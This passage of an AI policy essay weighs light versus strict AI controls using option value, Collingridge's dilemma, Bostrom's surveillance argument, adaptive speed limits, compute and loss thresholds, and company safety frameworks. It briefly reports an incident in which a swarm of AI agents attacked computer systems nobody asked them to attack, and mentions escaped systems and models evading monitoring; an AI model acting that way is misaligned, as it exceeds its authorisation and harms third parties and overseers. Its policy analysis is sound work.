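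Fisher later listed three conditions for this premium: the future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the options is irreversible. AI policy most often fails the second condition. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance. Researchers can find out within weeks whether a new model can break into a company's network, but not how a president elected in 2040 would use a licensing office.

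Taking the irreversible step may also be the only way to get the information. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the premium on keeping options open can then disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. In AI policy, a developer learns some things about a model only when millions of people use it, and citizens learn how officials will use a new power only after the officials have it. Small trials help with both, but a few hundred testers may not include anyone who would use the model for terrorism, and officials have a reason to behave well while their new power is being tested.

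The early proofs that keeping options open carries a premium covered all-or-nothing choices, such as clearing a forest or keeping it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely, provided that information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. Even when the premium exists, it may be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. If AI is similar, option value could settle a close decision but would rarely outweigh a large difference in risk.

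### Irreversible on both sides

Only one of the forest owner's choices was irreversible, but with AI, both light and strict controls can have irreversible results. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication or remove a ruler who has become truly entrenched. Light controls preserve the option of building a licensing system later, but they may destroy the option of keeping a dangerous model out of circulation. Strict controls preserve that second option, but they may entrench a ruler who never allows them to be loosened. The advice to keep options open is therefore no more help than the precautionary principle was.

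Sunstein makes the same point about climate change. Cutting greenhouse gases prevents damage that would last for centuries, but it also spends money that cannot be recovered and may lead countries to build nuclear power stations, which carry irreversible risks. He still thinks the losses from climate change justify the investment, but he bases this on a comparison of the losses on each side, because irreversibility alone could not settle the question.

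*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a pollution policy that costs $2 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of damage on average. The government can adopt it now or wait ten years, when it will learn whether each ton of pollution does 50% less or 50% more harm than expected. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy now, for a gain of $500 million. Waiting gains $87 million more, because there is an even chance that the government will never need to spend the $2 billion.

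Acting now becomes better than waiting if the damage lasts longer or the policy is easier to undo. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollution disappears, acting now is better by $162 million. At the original rate, but with 90 per cent of the policy's cost recoverable on repeal, it is better by $98 million. At that rate, acting now is better only if the government can recover at least about three-quarters of the cost.

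A policy that is easier to repeal is easier to justify early. People who want AI controls soon often resist easy repeal because they worry that a later government will weaken the rules. But offering a credible way to repeal the controls is one of the best ways to persuade someone who fears tyranny, since it reduces that person's risk. This works only if repeal will still be possible after officials have started using the powers.

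One of Pindyck's results seems to favour waiting on AI. When he makes the possible harms more extreme but keeps their average the same, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. Waiting saves money only when the policy turns out to be unnecessary, and it now saves more in that case. Greater uncertainty about a catastrophe is therefore a reason to wait in this example, although many people assume it is a reason to act sooner. However, the government in the example can always stop the pollution ten years later at the same price, while a government that waited until an AI system had escaped might have no policy left to adopt.

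Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility can make an environmental policy irreversible, and that this irreversibility often affects the best policy more than irreversible damage does. The same need not be true for AI, where the damage might include human extinction. Still, political inflexibility is likely to be a bigger problem with AI controls than with pollution rules, because officials could more easily use AI controls to stay in power.

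### Starting light or starting strict

The earlier three-policy example can show how much the ability to switch matters. Light and Strict controls each left a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in the world that suited it and a 30 per cent chance in the other. If the two worlds are equally likely, committing to Targeted now gives a 13.5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Suppose the government instead starts with Light and learns which world it is in. It then tightens to Strict if the technology is dangerous or keeps Light if institutions are fragile, so the later chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent either way. If having Light rather than Targeted controls during the wait adds 3 percentage points, the total is 8 per cent, well below 13.5 per cent.

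But the government may lose its chance to tighten. Someone might publish the weights of a dangerous model, or an AI company might become too powerful to regulate. Let e be the probability of this. The government is then left with Light, which has an average chance of catastrophe of 17.5 per cent, so the expected total, in per cent, is:

5(1 − e) + 17.5e + 3 = 8 + 12.5e

Waiting under Light is better than committing to Targeted only if e is below 0.44.

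Starting with Strict and loosening later works the same way. Let f be the probability that the government can no longer loosen the controls, perhaps because the officials who run them have become too powerful. If Strict also adds 3 points of risk during the wait, the total risk is 8 + 12.5f points, and this plan beats Targeted only if f is below 0.44. Starting with Light is better than starting with Strict when e is smaller than f, meaning that Light is easier to leave. If one start is riskier during the wait, each extra percentage point of risk matters as much as 8 percentage points of e or f.

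Both e and f are easy to underestimate. Being unable to tighten controls does harm only if the technology is dangerous, since Light is the right policy anyway if institutions are fragile. So e should be the chance of losing control of the technology if it is dangerous, which is presumably higher than the average across both worlds. Similarly, f should be the chance that leaders refuse to give up strict controls in a world where leaders tend to abuse them. A government's record of always repealing its emergency laws on time is little evidence about that world.

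The example also assumes that the government learns the truth. If the evidence sometimes points to the wrong world, the government will sometimes choose a policy with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even if the government never loses the chance to tighten, the evidence must be right more than 78 per cent of the time for starting with Light to be better than committing to Targeted.

The government could also start with Targeted and switch later. If g is the probability that it gets stuck there, the total is 5 + 8.5g. With e, f and g all at 0.3, this is about 7.6 per cent, compared with about 11.8 for starting with Light or Strict. Targeted carries less risk during the wait and is the least bad policy to be stuck with. Light is the better start only if Targeted is much harder to leave. For example, if the government could always tighten from Light, Light would be better when g was above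 about 0.35. g might be that high if even Targeted gave officials a chip register and shutdown powers that they would never give up.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The chance to change course usually shrinks as the evidence grows. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can still control a new technology, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses have by then invested in the technology, and other people have arranged their lives around it.

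Advocates of early control tend to quote Collingridge about the technology, but his dilemma also applies to the controls, so opponents could quote him too. When a legislature creates an AI licensing office, it doesn't know whether officials will use it to favour friendly companies. By the time any abuse is obvious, the office has staff, allies and confidential information about every major developer, which make it hard to reform.

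Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct, rather than try to forecast better. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several options available, finding mistakes quickly and keeping the "control cost" low, meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. He thought long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure were signs of inflexibility, and found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. The largest AI data centres have all four, and a worldwide network of monitored chip facilities would too, whereas a rule requiring companies to report accidents has none.

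This advice is useful, but Genus and Stirling observe that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence when others are more powerful. With AI controls, the people best placed to declare the policy a mistake may be the ones who benefit from it, and making the policy easy to change helps little if they refuse to change it.

Anthropic's recent policy advice is a practical example of the dilemma. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form AI's dangers would take, so laws might have missed the main ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws and other measures meant to "preserve optionality". Then its model Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI had become a serious danger to cybersecurity. Amodei now wants mandatory testing by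 outsiders and a government power to block releases, limited to four kinds of risk. He also wants governments to prepare so that they can tighten the rules faster if new dangers appear.

This is a light start followed by an attempt to tighten. The learning worked, at least for hacking, but the switch to tighter rules has been slow. Amodei worries that governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology, and notes that Congress can take several years to act. He runs a company that the rules would cover, so he is not a neutral judge of them. But the delay is a problem for any plan to wait for evidence and then legislate, because e includes the chance that the law arrives too late.

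### Machinery built before the emergency

Bostrom gives two reasons why an obvious reply to his vulnerable world hypothesis might fail. The reply is to wait until a devastating technology appears, and only then build the policing and global governance that he thinks it would require.

International agreement is slow even when everyone sees the danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of most of their weapons would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments have to negotiate terms, overcome opposition at home and set up an organisation to enforce the agreement. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

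Domestic surveillance also takes years to build and make reliable, but the need for it could arise with little warning. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes an article in *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The government might have only hours or days to respond, so any system that could stop the attacks would have to exist already.

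He suggests that a government could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused until an emergency. He admits that a later government would then inherit a working system of oppression and would only have to switch it on, a serious danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that police may turn on only with a warrant. Officials might follow the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and very useful to anyone who wanted to abuse them.

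A standby system thus makes it easier to tighten controls, including for the wrong reasons. In the three-policy example, a system that reduced e from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points for a government that started with Light. If both catastrophes are equally bad, the system would be worth having only if its existence added less than 5 points to the chance of tyranny.

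Bostrom thinks good design could reduce the danger. Under what he calls "structured transparency", the system would run only if several independent parties gave permission, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. This would help against a single corrupt official, but much less against a leader who could replace the people whose permission is needed, which would be easiest in an emergency.

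His most interesting argument is that building such a system might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. If well-meaning people build one in calm times, with time to test the safeguards and let courts and critics examine the design, they may prevent a frightened government from building a worse one during a crisis. A country with no system today could still have a very bad one next year, so people who fear tyranny should take this argument seriously.

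Let a be the chance that the calmly built system leads to tyranny, h the chance of a crisis severe enough to make a government build one in a hurry, and b the chance that the hurried system leads to tyranny. Building early reduces the risk of tyranny only if a is smaller than h × b, which is a fairly demanding condition. If b is 20 per cent and h is 30 per cent, a must be below 6 per cent.

The value of a has to account for every later government that inherits the system, including one that takes office in a crisis. That government could keep the cameras and suspend the safeguards, giving it a working system from its first day. Building the system early could therefore make the crisis more dangerous rather than less. But a system that prevented some attacks would also reduce the number of crises, which Bostrom could fairly count in its favour.

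Preparing in calm times is also politically difficult. Bostrom himself says that without clear evidence of danger, the will to take strong preventive action may never appear. A large surveillance system is therefore unlikely to get money and public support in calm times, and one that does get them may already be a response to a scare. The case for preparing early is more convincing for modest measures. A legislature could write an emergency law in advance, with limits on who may use it and for how long, without installing any cameras. A panicked government would then have a better law ready, and someone trying to seize power would gain very little from the text.

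For AI, the warning may often be longer than in the story about the blogger. Because open models lag behind closed ones, a government may have a few months after a dangerous ability first appears before anyone can download a model that has it. A few months is too short to pass most laws but long enough to use existing powers, which is a reason to settle legal authority early. It is only a weak reason to put everyone under constant surveillance. Stolen weights or an escaped system could leave only hours, so some equipment and trained staff would have to be ready in advance.

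### How to judge reversibility

Sunstein notes that environmentalists call a change irreversible when it is large and lasting and people cannot undo it except at very great cost. This is narrower than the sense in which every choice is irreversible because nobody can get the time back. For AI policy, it helps to ask who gains from keeping a measure, what would remain after it ended, and who could end it. The table gives rough answers for five measures in the United States.

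| Measure | Who gains from keeping it | What remains afterwards | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Researchers and the public | Published documents | Congress |
| Licensing office | Its officials and companies that already have licences | Staff and files on developers | Congress, perhaps against the president's wishes |
| Chip monitoring | Security agencies and equipment suppliers | Sensors, records and a list of chip owners | Congress, and foreign governments too if a treaty requires it |
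| Single state project | The president and the project's leaders | Data centres and the most advanced models | Mainly the president |
| Publishing open weights | Users and businesses that build on the model | Copies all over the world | Nobody |

Those who benefit from a measure will defend it. Licensed companies may come to like a system that keeps out new competitors, even if they opposed it at first. Weak control creates defenders too. Once thousands of businesses depend on an open model, a government that tries to restrict its successor will face their opposition.

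Repealing a policy achieves less when its effects outlast it. Hofbauer (2022), who studies proposals to cool the planet by putting particles in the stratosphere, separates socio-political reversibility from environmental reversibility. An institution may be able to stop a programme without being able to reverse its physical effects. *Reversible experiments* makes a similar distinction for nuclear energy, arguing that reversibility requires being able both to stop developing the technology and to undo its unwanted consequences. It concludes that burying high-level waste deep underground is not reversible. Similarly, an AI company can stop publishing model weights but can't retrieve those it has already released. Congress can abolish a chip register, but it can't easily prove that no intelligence agency kept a copy.

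Some effects fade even if nobody tries to reverse them. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, recommends asking both how far a change would fade by default and how far people could reverse it if they tried. If nobody updated it, a list of chip owners would become less useful within a few years as the owners replaced their chips. Secret police files stay useful for much longer, because a person's political history doesn't go out of date.

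The most important sign that a power will be hard to reverse is probably that repeal needs the consent of the person who holds it. Pols and Romijn, in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that a change is irreversible only for a particular party. A president may be able to give up an emergency power in an afternoon, even if nobody else can take it away. In the United States, Congress can grant a power by a simple majority in each house with the president's agreement, but if the president later vetoes the repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each house. The power is therefore much easier to create than to remove, unless the law contains a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date if Congress doesn't renew it.

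American environmental law offers a model for checking in advance whether a decision can be reversed. As Sunstein describes, federal agencies must list any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve, and courts have required them to study the effects before making such commitments. Congress could require a similar statement before it creates a new AI control and before a company publishes the weights of an advanced model. The government or company would have to name the people who could still reverse the decision five years later, though this requirement could not stop one that was determined to go ahead.

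## Rules that adjust as evidence arrives

A legislature that expects to learn more about AI can write a law whose rules change as evidence arrives. Such a law usually relies on a *trigger*, an observable event or test result, named in advance, that tightens or loosens a rule. Acting on a trigger is faster than passing a new law, and legislators can agree on one before they know which companies or officials it will hurt. Economists have worked out how such rules should behave in idealised conditions, and AI companies have tried applying them to themselves.

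### When slow adoption is best

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to have many harmful uses. In their model, each sector, such as banking or education, starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. If a "disaster" occurs, every sector using the new technology starts to suffer damage, and only some can switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's abilities, so a later disaster does more harm.

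Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year is mildly good news. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. While nothing happens, μ changes at the rate:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In the paper's numerical example, μ, the probability that a disaster is coming, starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds its expected loss from getting stuck with the technology after a disaster. That expected loss is the yearly chance of a disaster (μλ), multiplied by the sector's chance of getting stuck and by everything it would lose from then on if it were stuck. Sectors that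 could do little damage therefore switch first. If damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and the chance of getting stuck is 50 per cent, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should take longer to spread everywhere. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise its growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. By their formula, the safest sectors start sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, and only the more dangerous ones wait longer. A short delay sacrifices little when decades of rapid growth lie ahead, but a sector stuck with a harmful technology suffers damage that keeps growing. The 60 years also depends on how much people care about the distant future, and a less patient society would wait less. The example discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, which almost cancels growth of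 3.8 per cent, so damage a century away counts nearly as much as damage today.

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. A uniform tax delays every sector but cannot change the order in which they adopt, which matters because the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. The government can also ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, and leave the others free to choose.

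The ideal tax eventually falls to zero only if λ is larger than the technology's growth rate, so a government can plan to relax its controls only if people learn about the danger faster than the danger grows. That is far from certain for AI, because its abilities have been improving very quickly.

The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that evidence arrives at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does, so people learn as much about it by waiting as by using it. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or add to the risk, and they leave both possibilities for later work.

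### A quota against weak optimism

In their model the firms and the government also see the same evidence, but an AI developer usually knows more about its AI systems than any official does. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a regulator who cannot tell what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. The paper uses maximin, looking for the rule with the best worst case across everything the developer might learn. It treats research as irreversible, since people cannot unlearn how to build a bomb.

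The best rule is a fixed tax for starting the research, no further tax as it continues, and a hard quota beyond which it must stop. Below the quota, the developer loses nothing by responding to bad news. If the news is bad enough to make the developer stop, society would want it to stop too, because the developer is more eager to continue than society is.

The quota deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". Suppose, with invented numbers, that society and the developer each gain 1 from further research if the technology is beneficial, but society loses 10 and the developer only 2 if it is harmful. The developer continues if it thinks the chance of benefit is above 67 per cent, while society would want it to continue only above 91 per cent. A developer at 80 per cent therefore goes on when it should stop. This can continue for a long time if the harm would come as one sudden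 catastrophe, because each month without one keeps the developer just hopeful enough to go on. A hard quota limits how badly society can do in the worst case, while a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research does not.

A fixed quota would hold back a safe technology forever. If the regulator is also learning, it should adjust the quota, but only in response to changes in its own beliefs.

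### The speed limit

The same economists later added time to the problem in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026). In their model, a firm chooses a *technology level* in each period, meaning how far it has developed or deployed the technology. The level can never fall. The technology is either beneficial, so that a higher level is better for society, or harmful, so that a higher level is worse.

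People can learn about a technology's effects by doing, as its use grows and the effects become visible, or by waiting, as researchers study it while its level of use stays the same. Learning by doing is risky because nobody can reduce the level of use afterwards, while waiting delays the benefits. The two can also interact. A side effect may appear only when the technology is both widespread and several years old, and a later discovery can change how people interpret an earlier test.

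The firm sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. It is also more willing to take risks than the regulator, because it gets a disproportionate share of the gains or avoids some of the harm. The regulator may use any scheme of taxes, payments and bans, and may base it on everything the firm has done so far.

To set an *adaptive speed limit*, the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the firm itself with only its own information. This gives a cap for each date that depends on the news up to then. The firm may choose any level up to the cap without paying anything, but may not exceed it.

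Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no scheme gives society a better guarantee than the cap against the worst way the firm might learn. This holds even if the regulator is unsure how far the firm's interests differ from society's. No scheme can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the firm itself, because the firm might know nothing the regulator doesn't. The cap guarantees at least that much. When the firm stays below the cap, it has found a reason for caution, and because the firm is more willing to take risks than society, that reason is good enough for society too.

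An invented example shows how the cap moves. A firm can build a small or a large version of a technology, and the table gives the yearly value to society.

| | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is beneficial | 1 | 3 |
| Technology is harmful | −1 | −15 |

The firm gets the same gains as society but bears only a fifth of the harm. Looking one year ahead, society prefers the large version only if the technology has more than an 87.5 per cent chance of being beneficial. The firm prefers it if that chance is above about 58 per cent.

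The example covers two years, and the regulator's estimate starts at 70 per cent. The regulator sets the cap at the small version, which the firm builds. Early tests on it go well, and the estimate rises to 80 per cent. The firm now wants to build the large version at once, but society would lose 0.6 a year on average, so the regulator keeps the cap in place while researchers study the small version for a year. The study has an 80 per cent chance of going well. It does, the estimate rises to 95 per cent, and the regulator raises the cap. The large version is then worth 2.1 on average in the second year. If the study had gone badly, the estimate would have dropped to 20 per cent and the regulator would have left the cap unchanged. Society would then have lost 0.6 on average from the small version, which the firm could not have withdrawn, compared with 11.4 from the large one.

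If the firm privately finds a flaw during the study that lowers its own estimate to 50 per cent, it keeps to the small version even after the cap rises, as society would want. If the flaw lowers the estimate only to 70 per cent, the firm expands anyway, and the higher cap allows it. The theorem guarantees only that, averaged over everything the firm might find, society does at least as well as if the firm had found nothing.

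The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule for the remaining time would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee against both kinds of uncertainty.

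The cap is time-consistent because the regulator would choose it afresh at every date. After the good study, raising the cap gives society 2.1 instead of 0.9, and after the bad one, holding it avoids the loss of 11.4. If the regulator had also promised the firm a bonus for getting closer to the cap, it would later want to cancel the bonus, because a firm with bad private news would stop sooner without one. A firm that expected such changes could also adjust its behaviour to influence them.

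Waiting can also give people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best rule if a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, as long as that change is no easier at higher levels of the technology.

How much we can learn during a pause depends on the models available to study. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agrees that a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of such weak models to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a speed limit should allow fast progress at first and slow it once models are both dangerous and informative to study.

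### A regulator with its own interests

In both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's papers, the regulator wants exactly what society wants, so its power to set the speed limit carries no risk. The theorems therefore show how to restrain a reckless company, but they cannot show that a speed limit is a good policy when both too much and too little control risk catastrophe.

A model of the two-sided problem would need a regulator that gains something from holding power. It would need to treat the regulator's power as a second quantity that is hard to reverse and might grow with every year of inspections and enforcement. It would also need another body, such as a court or legislature, that learns about the regulator and can restrain it.

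Even a rough allowance for the risk of enforcing the cap can change whether it is worth having. In the example, once the early tests have gone well, the expected value to society over the two years is 2.16 with the cap and −1.2 without it, so the cap adds 3.36. If the powers needed to enforce it could lead to entrenched rule, a loss of 100 on the same scale, the cap is worth having only when the chance of that is below about 3.4 per cent.

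Time-consistency also looks less attractive if the regulator wants to stay in power. A regulator that shares society's interests needs no outside commitment, because it always wants to follow the rule. But a self-interested one will do whatever suits it at each date. It could keep the cap low for a critic's company after a good study, or raise it for a friend's after a bad one. Because the cap depends on the regulator's own information, the regulator could suppress or invent test results to justify either decision. Society would then want some rules that the regulator cannot revise.

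A legislature could cap the regulator's powers and raise the cap only as evidence of good conduct accumulates, much as the regulator does with the firm. The theorems do not extend to this arrangement, because a tight limit on the regulator may make the limit on the firm impossible to enforce. They also leave out rival firms and foreign governments, which might develop AI faster while one firm obeyed its limit.

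### Finding a number to limit

In the model, everyone can see the technology level. Legislators have to pick something they can measure, and they have often chosen the compute used to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's transparency law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that some had used far fewer operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He warned that a 10^26 threshold on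 its own could miss capable models, and said it had already missed the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

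The finding weakens any plan that assumes dangerous training always takes enormous amounts of compute. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be large enough to matter, if they are not already. The draft treaty described earlier is less exposed to this problem because it would ban training above 10^24. Compute can still be useful as a trigger, since the finding covers only "most" models, and a commenter on backslashN's post thinks the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26.

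A fixed compute threshold also becomes looser as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and would fall below Anthropic's preferred threshold as well. To keep the level of control constant, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring more small developers and harmless models under the rules.

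OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring *pretraining loss* instead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning uses rewards to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a plan in which each laboratory could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. The laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is close to an adaptive speed limit that firms impose on themselves. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress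 has come from using compute efficiently.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) details Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also change its training to make the loss worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. He would also track a model's abilities after training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants more attention to how much of the development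 work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

Directly testing a model's abilities avoids some of these problems, but a test can miss what a model can do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a test with a fixed budget can understate the length of the tasks a model can complete, because the budget runs out first on the longest ones. A rule triggered by such a test could take effect too late.

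Measuring how much AI speeds up research is harder still, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this at Anthropic with unusually good access. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's concern that the information could help other developers move faster is reasonable, but if a public trigger depends on secret evidence, outsiders have to trust both the company and its evaluator. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems cover cases where the firm knows more than the regulator, but not cases where the firm decides what the regulator finds out.

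A government could also limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. Companies would then have a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a deliberately broad definition because they would rather restrict some harmless work than leave real progress unrestricted. That makes sense if weak control is the only danger, but a broad definition also gives officials more projects to permit or forbid, which is a drawback for someone who also fears the regulator.

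### Promises that companies make to themselves

AI companies have used triggers in their own safety frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The basic form is an *if-then commitment*. If tests show that a model has a named dangerous ability, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, the company must have matching safeguards in place before it goes further. Such a trigger can be specific about the danger without anyone having to predict when it will arrive.

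A developer can still release a model that meets a trigger. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyberattacks and launched the model with safeguards. The protection a framework offers therefore depends on what it requires once a trigger is met and on who judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic had gone further by committing to pause if its safeguards fell behind, even if its competitors carried on, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. The theory of time-consistency may explain why such a promise is hard to keep. Making it is easy while the danger is far off. When the trigger is close, the company would have to give up revenue and perhaps its lead, and the danger would remain if rivals built the same thing a few months later. Even a well-meaning company can then convince itself that pausing would do no good. A regulator can sustain a speed limit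 more easily because it has no product to sell and can bind the competitors too.

One retreat by one company is limited evidence, and not every change to a safety framework is a broken promise. In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei writes that a rigid list of requirements for future models tends to go wrong. Requirements that hardly matter can take 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own policy. A company should be able to fix such mistakes, but a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise could give the same explanation, and outsiders can rarely tell the difference. Requiring an independent body to approve any change that weakens a trigger would help.

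Anthropic has since made smaller promises that are easier to check. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, but left limits on the pace of progress to agreements among companies and governments. In November, he proposed a legal "speed limit" on using new models to build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also said it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

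If a new generation of models arrived every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about a thirteenth of the cycle and a 90-day wait about half. That difference fits the February retreat, since a company will accept a short delay alone but wants a law that binds everyone before it accepts a long one. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not expect the voluntary wait to cost much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A waiting period is also cruder than an adaptive cap, because by itself it ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned. It needs evaluators who can use the time and somebody with the authority to extend it.

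Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for the race to slow down. Even a sound limit on everyone's speed can protect the leader's position, which is a good reason for someone other than the leader to set it.

### From disclosure to binding tests

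In his June essay, Amodei describes a similar sequence in law. The transparency laws that Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois came first, because companies' published test results and incident reports would show legislators which dangers were real. For the next stage, he calls for mandatory tests and a power to block or reverse releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. The tests would apply to models above a compute threshold and cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He thinks a third stage may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, but he doesn't want to legislate for it yet.

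Requiring disclosure before binding tests is sensible, since each stage produces information the next one needs and disclosure adds little to a government's power. But nobody had written down in advance what evidence would justify moving to binding tests. Amodei decided it was time largely because of what his own company's model could do, and Congress had no obligation to agree.

The transparency laws could have included the trigger. A legislature could have specified that outside testing would become compulsory within 90 days after independent testers found a model able to carry out a specific kind of attack. That would have removed much of the delay that Amodei complains about. It would also have reassured his opponents, because the stricter rules would never have taken effect if no model had reached that point. The drawback is that legislators would have had to choose the test years earlier,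 and might have picked the wrong one.

### Rules that tighten and never loosen

All of Amodei's stages lead towards stricter control, and his essay does not describe what evidence would justify loosening it again. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, by contrast, control never tightens. The cap can rise, but bad news only freezes it, because no one can undo the level already reached. Real governments can sometimes go further and make a company withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. They are also under more pressure to tighten rules than to loosen them, because an official who relaxes a rule shortly before an accident may lose their job, while keeping a useless rule for ten years will probably draw complaints only from the companies it burdens.

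The evidence for loosening rules is also harder to notice, because it consists of long periods without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner updates a little after each day without one, but legislators seldom meet to discuss the absence of accidents.

Strict rules can make this worse by suppressing the evidence. In their numerical example, 20 quiet years reduce the probability of disaster from 20 per cent to about 8. If strict controls prevent nine out of ten of the disasters that would have revealed a dangerous technology, the same 20 years reduce it only to about 18 per cent. This is because such controls make a quiet period likely even if the technology is dangerous. Officials could truthfully say, even after another 20 years, that they still had no proof of safety.

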